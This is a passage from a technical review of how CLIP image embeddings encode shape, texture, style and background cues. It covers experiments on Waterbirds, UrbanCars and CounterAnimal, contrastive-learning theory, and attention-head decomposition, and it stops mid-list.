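Gavrikov and colleagues mainly studied vision-language models, which feed the output of an image encoder, often a frozen CLIP encoder, into a large language model that answers questions. The language model cannot recover a cue that is missing from the encoder's output, yet the combined models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points lower to 7.4 points higher than that of their own encoders. One model's shape bias also ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded, while the share of answers that matched either shape or texture changed little.

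Gavrikov and colleagues conclude that the encoder's output contains both shape and texture information, and that the language model then mostly uses one of them. This conclusion is about the list of vectors that the language model receives for each image, so it doesn't establish that CLIP's single final embedding preserves both cues equally well.

### Removing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the cue-conflict images favour texture. The style-transfer network spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture covers more of the picture than the shape does. The network also carries over colours and recognisable parts of the object that supplied the texture. The comparison with people is also flawed, because participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outline of each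 class, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

They instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They took 50 images from each of 16 classes. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a grid of 9 tiles and shuffled them. A grid of 36 tiles also disrupted the shapes of parts. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from a list of class names instead of icons. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

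| Cue that the change weakens | People | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 96.5% | 83.2% | 95.9% |
| Local shape | 76.3% | 27.6% | 75.8% |
| Texture | 97.9% | 79.5% | 94.9% |
| Colour | 99.9% | 92.4% | 98.4% |

Even the ResNet-50 depended much more on local shape than on texture. CLIP came closest to people overall, which Burgert and colleagues take as a sign that training on images and text encourages human-like representations. But DeiT, an image classifier trained without text, retained 73.0% of its accuracy without local shape and 92.6% with weakened texture. A better training recipe for the ResNet-50 raised the accuracy it retained without local shape from 27.6% to 61.8%. Language can therefore account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage over the original ResNet-50.

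The filter weakens texture but doesn't remove it. In a check with almost the same settings, it left about half of the texture and 80% of the shape, by the measures that Burgert and colleagues used. Burgert and colleagues scored every model by its ImageNet class outputs, so the CLIP column shows results for a classifier built on the encoder, not distances between frozen embeddings.

The two tests are compatible because they measure different things. A classifier that can recognise an object from either its shape or its texture, and picks between them at random when they conflict, would have a shape bias of 50% but lose no accuracy when one cue disappears. CLIP's results look much like this. It often classifies by texture when the cues conflict, but it rarely needs texture when the shape is intact. Neither test measures whether two images with the same texture lie close together in the embedding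 space.

### Recovering style from the embedding

A probe is a small network trained to predict a property of an image from its frozen embedding. In *Substance or Style*, Rashtchian, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) altered ImageNet pictures in 30 ways, including blur, noise, colour changes and style transfer. They then used a probe to identify which alteration, if any, each picture had undergone. The probe was right 96.5% of the time with CLIP embeddings and at least 93% of the time with each of the other five encoders.

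A harder version grouped the alterations into nine categories and tested the probe on some alterations that were not in its training data. The style-transfer category had thirteen styles, six used in training and seven used only in testing. On the seven test-only styles, the probe recognised style transfer in 86.2% of the CLIP embeddings. The figures were 69.6% for ALIGN, another image-text model, 54.3% for SimCLR, which learns from images alone, and 41.9% for a classifier trained on ImageNet labels. CLIP's embeddings thus represent different transferred styles similarly enough for a probe trained on some to recognise others.

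Rashtchian and colleagues found that encoders whose embeddings held more information about the alterations did not perform worse on altered images. They also trained a single small network to predict both the object and the alteration, and it did well on both tasks. They conclude that insensitivity to the alterations does not explain these encoders' robustness. These results are more direct evidence than any ImageNet-R score that an embedding can support correct labels and still encode style.

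Probes can detect a cue that hardly affects distances, which is the opposite limitation from that of accuracy tests. Suppose style shifts every embedding by +0.05 or −0.05 along one direction, and everything else adds variation along it with a standard deviation of 0.01. A threshold at zero then identifies the style with an error rate of less than one in a million. But sharing a style adds only 0.0025 to the similarity of two images, and differing in style subtracts the same amount. The total difference of 0.005 is about an eighth of the 0.041 drop in similarity that a change of background caused in UrbanCars.

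A high probe score therefore shows that the embedding contains style information, but not that style dominates it. The probe of Rashtchian and colleagues also had a hidden layer of 2,048 units, so it could combine weak signals from many directions. The score doesn't show whether style affects which images lie close together, but paintings provide some evidence on that.

### Paintings and painters

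*Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* found signs that features other than style dominate the embeddings of paintings. It also compared how well CLIP matches content and style to text, using 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. The model that did best on style ranked the correct summary first for 81.4% of the works, but the correct style name first for only 45.7%. The correct style was among its top five for 83.1%.

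This suggests that content outweighs style, but the comparison doesn't isolate the two. The summaries mention style and period as well as subject. Each summary also describes a particular painting, while a prompt such as "an artwork in Baroque style" has to cover hundreds. Many of the errors were between neighbouring styles with vague boundaries, such as Impressionism and Post-Impressionism.

Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, compared paintings directly, without using text. The dataset has 320 works from four twentieth-century movements, with eight artists per movement and ten works per artist. Ashton assigned each painting the most common movement among its five nearest neighbours in the embedding space of a small CLIP model. This was correct for 86.9% of the works, compared with 25% by chance.

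But the neighbours could include other works by the same painter, so a Dalí might count as Surrealist only because it lay next to other Dalís. CLIP's embeddings do carry information about the artist, since the same procedure identified the painter 46.6% of the time, against a chance rate of about 3%. Ashton therefore excluded each painter's other works from the possible neighbours and repeated the test.

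| Movement | All works allowed as neighbours | Same painter excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract Expressionism | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| Cubism | 85.0% | 80.0% |
| Impressionism | 93.8% | 90.0% |
| Surrealism | 71.3% | 51.3% |
| All four | 86.9% | 76.6% |

Impressionist and Cubist paintings are close to others from the same movement, even those by different painters. Much of the apparent grouping of Surrealist paintings came from similarity between works by the same artist, especially Miró and Masson. When an artist's own paintings were excluded as possible matches, Miró's works matched Surrealism only 10% of the time and Masson's only 20%. Surrealism also had the lowest accuracy in a larger CLIP model, in DINOv2 and in a ResNet-50. DINOv2 learns from images alone, so CLIP's text encoder cannot be the general cause of this low accuracy.

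An accuracy of 76.6% is still three times the chance rate, so something associated with artistic movement clearly affects which paintings lie close together. Some of the effect may come from subject matter rather than style, because Ashton did not match the movements for subject, and Impressionist landscapes differ from Cubist still lifes in what they depict as well as how. The movements also don't form tight groups. With all works included, the average score was 0.066 on a scale from −1 to 1 that compares how close works lie to their own movement and to the nearest other one. Paintings of one movement can be each other's nearest neighbours even when movement accounts for little of the overall distance between works.

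In some collections, though, a cue other than subject matter may be the main source of variation. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (Asperti, 2026) combined human paintings with AI-generated ones and found the two directions along which their CLIP embeddings varied most. The human and AI-generated works largely separated along these directions, although the calculation did not use that distinction. The separation persisted when the images were converted to greyscale, cropped, or greatly reduced in resolution. One of the AI collections came from only 73 prompts, so differences in subject may contribute to the separation.

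Asperti also moved four AI-generated paintings a distance of 0.21 to 0.47 in the plane of those two directions by changing pixels by at most 5% of their range, which people could barely see. Subject cannot explain this result. The squared distances are 0.04 to 0.22, while changing the background in UrbanCars added 0.08 on average. Asperti searched for the most effective pixel changes, so ordinary images will rarely differ in this way. But an image's position along the directions in which a collection varies most can evidently depend on features that a viewer would not recognise as content or style.

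## What happens when the background changes?

Drawings and paintings change how an object looks. To test the effect of the background, researchers keep the object and change the scene, either by pasting the object onto another background or by collecting photographs of the same kind of animal in an unusual place.

### Birds on the wrong background

In the Waterbirds test images, bird and background are unrelated. Mertia and colleagues classified these images in two ways, using a CLIP model without debiasing (ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images).

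| Classifier | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Class prompts (zero-shot) | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Linear classifier on the same embeddings | 88.5% | 73.7% |

The linear classifier and the prompts differ by only 2 points overall but by 34 points in the worst group. In the classifier's training set, 95% of the birds have their usual background, so it could have classified most of them correctly from the background alone. It still relied on the background less than the prompts did. As on UrbanCars, the embeddings contain more information about the class than the prompts extract.

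Low worst-group accuracy can have causes other than the background. If the prompts favoured "landbird" for every picture, accuracy on waterbirds would be low on any background. Comparing accuracy for the same kind of bird on both backgrounds separates the two explanations, and *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports these accuracies for an OpenAI CLIP model.

| | On water | On land |
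|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| Landbirds | 90.5% | 99.1% |

Accuracy drops by 18.2 points for waterbirds on land and by 8.6 points for landbirds on water. A fixed preference for one label would not depend on the background, so the two figures in each row would be equal.

### Why the baselines disagree

The worst group in that table stands at 70.1%, about 30 points above the zero-shot result of Mertia and colleagues. Other published baselines are just as scattered, including those of Dai and Joshi (2024), in *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Models through Visual Representations*, and Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*

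| Measured by | Image encoder | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertia and colleagues | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Wu and Cai | ViT-L/14 | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| Wu and Cai | ViT-B/16 | 79.8% | 25.8% |
| Wu and Cai | ViT-B/32 | 69.1% | 41.5% |
| Dai and Joshi | ViT | 90.4% | 35.7% |
| Dai and Joshi | ResNet | 92.9% | 36.1% |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | ViT-L/14 | – | 83.6% |

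The choice of model accounts for some of this. In Wu and Cai's tests, ViT-B/16 beats ViT-B/32 by 10.7 points overall but trails it by 15.7 points in the worst group, where bird and background conflict.

Prompts probably matter too, because the word "waterbird" names the usual background. But Wu and Cai worded their prompts almost the same way as Dai and Joshi, so wording can't explain the difference between their results.

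Researchers can also regenerate Waterbirds from its two source collections, pairing the birds with new backgrounds. The smaller test groups have 642 images each, so a new random pairing would typically change the worst-group accuracy by about two points. Larger changes would require a systematic difference, such as different kinds of scenes.

None of this comes close to explaining the 83.6%. Rubinstein and colleagues also report 87.2% for the worst UrbanCars group with ViT-L/14, where Mertia and colleagues measured 0% with class prompts. The two teams must have set up the classification very differently, so subtracting one team's baseline from another's result would be a mistake.

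Papers also differ in how they calculate overall accuracy. Some count every test image once, while others weight each group by its share of the training set. Dai and Joshi list 3,498 landbirds on land in that set, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. The four accuracies from *Perceptual Grouping* average 96.1% with those weights and 87.0% with equal weights.

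Dai and Joshi evidently weight each group by its share of the training data when they compute averages. Their linear classifier averages 97.8% with 72.3% in its worst group, which is possible only if that group has less than 8% of the weight, whereas even the smallest groups make up 11% of the test set. Their worst-group figure is close to Mertia and colleagues' 73.7%, although the overall figures are nine points apart.

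### Taking the background away

If the background causes the errors, removing it should prevent them. Dai and Joshi erased it using the bird outlines supplied with the dataset. In all three encoders they tried, zero-shot accuracy rose for both mismatched groups but fell for waterbirds on water, because the water had been helping CLIP label those birds correctly. A linear classifier on ViT embeddings had a worst-group accuracy of 91.1% without backgrounds and 72.3% on the original images, with almost the same overall accuracy.

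But an erased background still fills most of the picture, and CLIP may place a blank area closer to one class prompt than to the other. Wu and Cai's method, SegDebias, tries to remove that preference as well. It works as follows:

1. A detector finds the bird from the prompt "Photo of a bird", and a segmentation model traces its outline.
2. CLIP embeds the rest of the picture without the bird.
3. An optimiser changes the background until its similarities to the class prompts differ by less than 0.001.
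4. The original bird goes back into the altered background, and CLIP classifies the result as usual.

The method needs no labels for the backgrounds and no further training. Wu and Cai compared it with simpler replacements, using ViT-L/14.

| Input | Overall | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 84.4% | 45.3% |
| Bird alone | 88.9% | 56.5% |
| Background filled with Gaussian noise | 60.2% | 33.9% |
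| Bird on a random noisy background | 86.2% | 64.3% |
| Bird on a neutralised background | 88.2% | 71.6% |

The 26.3-point gain from neutralising the background is strong evidence that the background causes many of the errors, since the bird's own pixels stay the same. The choice of replacement also matters. Worst-group accuracy was lower with Gaussian noise than with the original scenes, even though the noise carries no information about land or water. An experiment that blanks out the background can therefore understate its effect or introduce a new bias.

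SegDebias is not a perfect test either. It balances the background on its own, but the encoder processes bird and background together, so a balanced background may still bias the result once the bird is back. The optimiser also works directly on the similarities to the class prompts, and Asperti's experiment with AI-generated paintings showed that barely visible pixel changes can move an embedding a long way. The altered scene may therefore still show a lake, with only its effect on the score cancelled. The remaining 28.4% of errors in the worst group could come from these problems, from bad outlines or from birds that are hard to classify.

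With smaller encoders, removing background cues raised worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 36.4% for ViT-B/16 and from 41.5% to 50.2% for ViT-B/32, but lowered overall accuracy by 5 and 8 points, respectively. The background can be a useful clue when most backgrounds match the class or when the encoder represents the bird poorly.

Rubinstein and colleagues cut out each object in the picture, put it on a grey background and enlarged it. This raised worst-group accuracy from 83.6% to 96.0%, but they used the correct label to select the cut-out, choosing the one that gave the correct class the highest probability. They use this method only to judge the cut-outs separately from the problem of choosing one. When they chose by the confidence of five CLIP models instead, worst-group accuracy was 86.8%.

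### Animals in unusual places

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built CounterAnimal, a dataset for testing how much the background matters in ordinary photographs rather than in images with pasted birds. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations, discarded unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand, with categories such as snow, grass and water.

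They then classified the photographs with a CLIP model (ViT-B/32) trained on LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned images. They kept the animals for which the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. This left 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. For example, the model correctly classified 97.6% of the polar bear photographs with snow backgrounds and 70.9% of those with grass.

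The table shows results for several models that chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (used to choose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
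| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| Classifier ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| Classifier ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |

The drop is smaller for larger encoders. Among models trained on LAION-2B, it shrinks from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for the much larger ViT-bigG/14. More data alone helps little. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B, which has about five times as many images, reduces the drop by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 1.6 for ViT-L/14. Stricter data filtering helps more, as the DataComp-1B result shows.

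The model used to choose the groups has the largest drop in the table. This is expected, because some of its mistakes happened by chance and the selection collected them in the hard group. The prompt also affects the drop, which fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points for this model when Wang and colleagues averaged the text embeddings of 80 differently worded prompts. They suspect that their selection was fitted more to the single prompt they had used than to the model.

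They also checked whether the easy backgrounds are common on the web. They searched the LAION-5B collection for each animal and counted the backgrounds in the highest-ranked images. The easy background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals in their tally. Polar bears, for example, appeared 17 times on snow and once on grass. Arctic foxes were an exception, appearing 23 times on snow and 26 times on grass even though snow was their easy background. Frequency therefore explains most but not all of the pattern.

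### Are ImageNet classifiers less dependent on background?

On CounterAnimal, classifiers trained on ImageNet lose less accuracy when the background changes than CLIP models of the same architecture. Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is not always more robust, and that benchmarks designed around ImageNet models made it look more robust than it is.

Their follow-up weakens the comparison. When they repeated the procedure using an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 to choose the groups, the order reversed. They called the result CounterAnimal-I.

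| Architecture and training | Drop when CLIP chose the groups | Drop when an ImageNet model chose them |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's CLIP | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet classifier | 15.5 | 22.9 |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's CLIP | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet classifier | 10.0 | 18.4 |

Each kind of model does worse on photographs chosen for the failures of its own kind, so the choice of photographs determines which kind scores higher. Neither set of photographs shows that one kind of training makes a model less dependent on background in general. Comparing the two sets does show that the two kinds of model have trouble with different backgrounds. For ostriches, the hard background was water when the photographs were chosen for CLIP's failures and rock when they were chosen for the ResNet's.

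*From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP with linear classifiers on misleading visual cues, using cases discovered in CLIP and 50 artefacts already known from the dataset. CLIP was more robust than the classifiers, and larger CLIP models again did better. However, CLIP was considerably worse than the classifiers when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the picture contained writing.

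### How much of the drop comes from the background?

A polar bear on grass may differ from one on snow in more than its background. It may be thinner, dirtier, further from the camera or in a different pose. Rubinstein and colleagues tested this by cutting the animals out and placing them on a grey background. The gap between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, which suggests that a little under half of it came from the background. They conclude that the background is a factor but perhaps not the main one, and that much of the gap may exist because other differences make the hard photographs harder to classify.

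That estimate is rough. They again used the true label to choose the cut-out, though choosing without it gave nearly the same gap, 8.8 points. Enlarging the cut-out also helps with distant animals, so part of the reduction may be due to size. They report a much smaller reduction, from 17.0 to 15.2 points, for AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as an extra image channel. But AlphaCLIP still receives the whole picture, so this result is only weak evidence of what would happen without the background.

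In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) attribute even less to the background. They group parts of a picture that CLIP represents similarly into regions, then block the encoder's attention to one region at a time. They rate a region as more important the more this lowers the picture's similarity to the predicted class. They count an error as background-driven if the important regions overlap mainly with the background.

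With ViT-B/16, they found errors on 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. They classed 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors as background-driven, which is 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones. By this count, background-driven errors account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled as a cheetah.

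This is probably too low, because a background can cause an error without being the main evidence for the predicted class. Suppose the animal contributes 0.200 to the jaguar score and 0.198 to the cheetah score, and the grass adds 0.001 and 0.005 respectively. CLIP then predicts "cheetah" because of the grass, although almost all of the cheetah score comes from the animal. Agarwal and colleagues' method would count this as a confusion between similar animals. A fairer test would measure how each region affects the difference between the two scores.

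Their own benchmark, COVAR, points to a larger effect. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, from beaches to kitchens. ViT-B/16 lost 23.8 points on average compared with the original photographs. The losses ranged from little or nothing in three classes to more than 50 points in three others. Agarwal (2026) reports in the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter* that people who checked the edited images gave them 4.86 out of 5 for how well the object was preserved.

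COVAR also has versions in which the object is smaller or seen from another viewpoint. ViT-B/16 scored 52.2% on the images with only the background changed, 25.0% with smaller objects and 26.1% with new viewpoints. The share of errors classed as background-driven rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for smaller objects, but only to 16.8% for new viewpoints, so almost equal drops in score can have different causes.

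### What pasted and natural backgrounds can prove

In datasets with pasted backgrounds, such as UrbanCars and Waterbirds, the background must be responsible when accuracy falls on mismatched images. But the cut edges, odd lighting and implausible scenes may make CLIP depend on the background more or less than it does with ordinary photographs. Edited images such as COVAR's share some of these problems, and their settings can be even stranger.

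Natural photographs show how much accuracy users can expect to lose when animals appear in unusual places, but they can't isolate the cause, because the animal's behaviour, its distance from the camera and the light change along with the setting. CounterAnimal also chooses its backgrounds according to a model's errors, so its accuracy drops reflect deliberately difficult cases, not a typical change of scene.

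The two kinds of evidence show that backgrounds cause errors in zero-shot CLIP and that its accuracy falls substantially on real photographs with unusual backgrounds. It is still uncertain how much of that fall the background itself causes, but the most direct estimate available is a little under half.

### A photo of pasture

A natural way to remove a background is to describe it in words, embed the description and delete that direction from the image embeddings. This assumes that the text vector represents only the background.

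Dai and Joshi tested the assumption with camels and cows, and with polar bears and pandas. They collected 800 to 1,000 photographs per category and excluded any that showed the thing named in the prompt, so the photographs they compared with "a photo of pasture" contained no visible pasture. The embedding of that prompt was still closer to photographs of cows than to photographs of camels. The embedding of "a photo of desert" was closer to the camel photographs, so cow photographs are not simply closer to every text. "A photo of a camel" was also closer to photographs of empty deserts than to photographs of empty pastures. For loosely related pairs, such as dogs with forests and deserts, they found no comparable difference.

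They conclude that CLIP's text vector for an object also encodes whatever usually appears with that object. But a similarity is computed from a text vector and an image vector, so it can't show which of them contains the association. The image encoder might add pasture features to the embedding of every cow photograph, whatever the background. Some of the cow photographs may also show barns or fences, which tend to appear with pasture in captions.

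For anyone who wants to delete the direction, it makes little difference where the association lies. Take two perpendicular axes, one running from camel to cow and one from no pasture to pasture. Suppose that the text vector for pasture is u = (0.3, 0.954), so it leans slightly towards cow. A cow and a camel photographed without any pasture differ only in class, by d = (1, 0). Deleting u changes the difference to

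d − (d·u)u = (0.91, −0.29)

The deletion has shrunk the class difference by 9%. It has also made the two images differ along the pasture axis, where they had been equal, and the cow is now less pasture-like than the camel. This new link between class and background is in the opposite direction from the original one.

On Waterbirds, the harm can be much greater. When Dai and Joshi deleted the text direction for each image's general background (land or water), zero-shot worst-group accuracy fell from 35.7% to 17.5%. Deleting the directions for more specific descriptions, such as "a photo of bamboo forest", instead raised it to 46.6%, so contamination does not make every text direction useless.

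Directions for different cues can also overlap. For UrbanCars, Mertia and colleagues derived one direction from descriptions of the background and another from descriptions of the object beside the car. After they removed what both directions shared with the class, the two still had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, treat the same associations as an advantage. They reason that if images and texts share biases, a bias found in text can guide the correction of images without any photographs. Contamination supports the first half of that argument, since the text embeddings do reflect which animals and places go together. But it also makes the correction harder, because when a vector links pasture with cows, we can't tell from the vector alone which part is safe to delete.

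## Why does training keep these cues, and where in the network do they sit?

CLIP must have learned to link cows with pasture from its training pairs. Training rewards the encoder for matching each image with its own caption, so it also rewards encoding any visible property that helps with the match, whether or not that property belongs to the object.

Suppose 1% of the 32,768 images in a batch show dogs and 2% are watercolours, independently, and one caption is "a watercolour of a dog". If the encoder records neither class nor style, all the images are equally likely matches and the loss for this caption is ln 32,768, or 10.4. Recording the class leaves about 328 candidates and a loss of 5.8. Recording the style as well leaves about 7 candidates and a loss of 1.9. Style therefore lowers the loss by 3.9, almost as much as the 4.6 for class.

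People do describe pictures this way. The Flickr searches behind ImageNet-R presumably worked because users had named the style as well as the object.

A property that captions never mention can also help match images to captions, if it tends to occur with one that they do mention. For example, a brown shape on pasture is more likely to be a cow than the same shape in a kitchen. Theoretical work on contrastive training, which CLIP uses, treats these unmentioned properties differently from the mentioned ones, and their effect is harder to undo.

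### What two views of a picture share

The theory began with image-only training, where an encoder learns to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same image. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models an image as x = f(c, s), where the content c is whatever the alterations leave unchanged and the style s is whatever they may change. Under these definitions, the background counts as content if the alterations never touch it.

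With very many comparison images, the training loss behaves like

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

where g is the encoder, x̃ is the altered copy, and the entropy H measures how widely the embeddings spread. The theorem states that an encoder that minimises this loss, with exactly as many outputs as there are content variables, keeps all of the content and none of the style. The proof runs as follows:

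1. An encoder that depends only on content gives both copies the same embedding, so the first term is zero.
2. Some such encoder also spreads its embeddings evenly over the allowed range, which maximises the entropy. The loss can therefore reach its minimum.
3. Any other encoder that reaches the minimum must also give both copies the same embedding. If its output depended on style anywhere, some alterations would change the output, and the first term would be above zero.
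4. Embeddings that fill the range evenly cannot merge different contents, so the content can be recovered from them.

The cues that training keeps depend on how the copies are altered. One test used computer-rendered scenes of seven kinds of object. When the copies differed only by small crops, the embeddings predicted the background's hue perfectly (R² = 1.00) but identified the object only 14% of the time, which is chance. The hue was probably enough to match two crops of the same scene. When colour distortion was added, the embeddings identified the object every time, and the R² for background hue fell to 0.02.

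Style can also remain predictable from embeddings after an encoder has discarded it. In simulations where content influenced style, the embeddings predicted style with an R² of 0.80 because they retained the content, which accounted for most of the variation in style.

### From two crops to an image and its caption

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues, 2023) extended the theorem to two kinds of data, such as images and texts. In its model, some properties are always shared by the image and text, some are shared only sometimes, and some occur in just one of them. If the embedding has exactly one dimension for each always-shared property, training recovers the always-shared properties and drops everything else.

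The test used rendered scenes with automatically written captions. Each caption gave the object's shape and position correctly. It also named the object's colour, but the word came from one of three palettes, chosen at random, so the colour in the image did not fully determine the word. No caption mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour.

The trained image encoder kept shape and position unless the embedding had fewer than three or four dimensions, and with enough dimensions it also kept the object's colour. It mostly dropped the three unmentioned properties at every embedding size. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude that contrastive training without a limit on capacity can encode any shared property, even one shared unreliably. CLIP's embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so they should also keep a style or place that only some captions mention.

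*On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning* (2025) reports that the learned representation excludes properties that captions omit or distort, whatever their causal links with other properties. This can help the encoder focus on properties that are stable across images and texts.

Real photographs and captions break most of the theorem's assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens in practice |
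|---|---|
| Captions always mention the shared properties | One caption names the breed, another the place or the painter |
| Properties found only in the image are independent of the shared ones | Cows usually stand on pasture, even when the caption just says "cow" |
| The image determines its content exactly | Objects may be tiny, blurred or partly hidden |
| The embedding has one dimension per content variable | Nobody knows the right number, and CLIP has dimensions to spare |
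| All properties vary continuously | Species and art movements are categories |

The second and third failures together explain why training keeps background cues that captions don't mention. Pasture helps match a photograph to the word "cow" when the cow is a distant brown patch, though it would add nothing if every photograph showed its cow clearly.

The claim that encoders drop properties that captions don't mention also fits CLIP poorly. Rashtchian and colleagues could detect blur and noise by probing CLIP embeddings, although captions seldom mention them. Captions may hint at them indirectly, as when "vintage" describes a photo with film grain. Another possible explanation is that CLIP has not reached the minimum that the theorem describes.

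### A background that captions leave out

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, worked out how much weight such a cue gets. They assume linear encoders and a simplified loss without the exponentials. The similarity between an image with properties aᵢ and a text with properties bⱼ is then approximately

$$\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_i\,b_j$$

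where Cᵢⱼ measures how strongly property i in images goes with property j in their captions across the training data.

In their main example, each image has a cow property and a grass property. The cow property averages +1 for cows and −1 for the other class, with variance σ². The grass property is close to +1 or −1 and matches the class with probability p. When an image is scored against a prompt that mentions only the class, the cow property gets weight 1 + σ² and the grass property gets weight 2p − 1. With σ = 1 and p = 0.95, these weights are 2 and 0.9, so grass raises the score for "cow" even though the prompt doesn't mention grass.

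Contrastive training reduces the dependence on grass but doesn't remove it. As p approaches 1, the formula gives an accuracy of 93% for animals on their usual background and 69% for animals on the wrong one. A classifier that ignored grass would score 84% on both. Xue and colleagues prove that a classifier trained on labels scores at most 33% on the wrong background in this setting.

Leaving grass out of the captions does not change its weight, because the weight 2p − 1 comes from the link between grass in the image and the word "cow" in the caption. Describing the animal does help. If captions say only "cow", without its colour or shape, accuracy on the wrong background falls from 69% to 50%. Describing the shade of the grass has almost no effect. An experiment with handwritten digits on red and blue backgrounds gave the same pattern.

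Whether a projection could later remove the grass cue depends on what the captions mention. When captions mention both cow and grass, the scores depend on two different combinations of the image's properties, so the embedding must keep them apart. If captions described only the cow, every score would depend on the single sum 2 × cow + 0.9 × grass. An encoder that kept only that sum would have merged the cue with the class, and no linear map could separate them. CLIP lies between these cases, because many captions mention grass in pictures without cows.

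### Captions about other things

Xue and colleagues give a second example in which those other pictures matter. Each class has a defining property and a companion property α times as strong, which always accompanies it in that class's training pictures. Both properties also occur in pictures of other classes, where they are β times as strong and unrelated to each other. For instance, trees usually have green leaves, but bare trees appear behind wolves and ski slopes. A caption that mentions the bare tree weakens the link between "tree" and green.

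For α = 10 and β = 1/3, a classifier trained on labels reaches at most 60% accuracy when the link no longer holds. Contrastive training reaches 100%, but according to the formula, only with about 3,600 classes or more. Even with twice that many classes, captions would have to mention each incidental property at least half the time, which web captions are unlikely to do. Below that rate, accuracy is at most 50%.

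Xue and colleagues also trained models on real captions from two datasets, MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions. Replacing the captions with bare class labels made the models less robust on altered versions of ImageNet. They mostly froze the encoders and trained only a small network on top, so the result only modestly supports an account of how CLIP learned.

One of their predictions fails on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. They expect a linear classifier trained on the embeddings to be less robust than zero-shot prompts because it learns from labels, but the linear classifiers of Mertia and colleagues did far better than the prompts in the worst group. The theory assumes an ideal prompt with no trace of the background, whereas CLIP's text vector for an animal also reflects its usual surroundings. The theory also does not directly address the similarity between two images, since its formula covers only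 image-text scores.

### An embedding as a sum over attention heads

If CLIP encodes backgrounds partly for their own sake, some parts of the network may specialise in them. This is fairly easy to check in vision transformers (ViTs).

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each by a vector. One additional vector, the class token, is the same for every image at the start and becomes the basis of the embedding. In each layer, several attention heads gather information from the patches and add their results to the class token. A small network called an MLP then adds its own result. Each layer adds to what is already there, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all the additions. A linear map turns this sum into the embedding, which is therefore also a sum:

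x = start + Σ (attention heads in all layers) + Σ (MLPs in all layers)

This holds before the embedding is rescaled to length one. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the formula to measure each part's direct contribution. They replaced a part's contribution with its average over many images, which removes the information specific to any one image. Doing this to all the MLPs of ViT-L/14 lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Almost all of the direct contribution came from the last four attention layers, which together have 64 heads in this model.

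Each head's contribution has the same dimensions as a text embedding, so the two can be compared. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled the heads with a procedure called TextSpan:

1. Collect the head's contributions for many images.
2. From 3,498 short descriptions, most of them general phrases written by ChatGPT, choose the one along whose text embedding the contributions vary most.
3. Remove that direction from the contributions and the remaining descriptions, then repeat.

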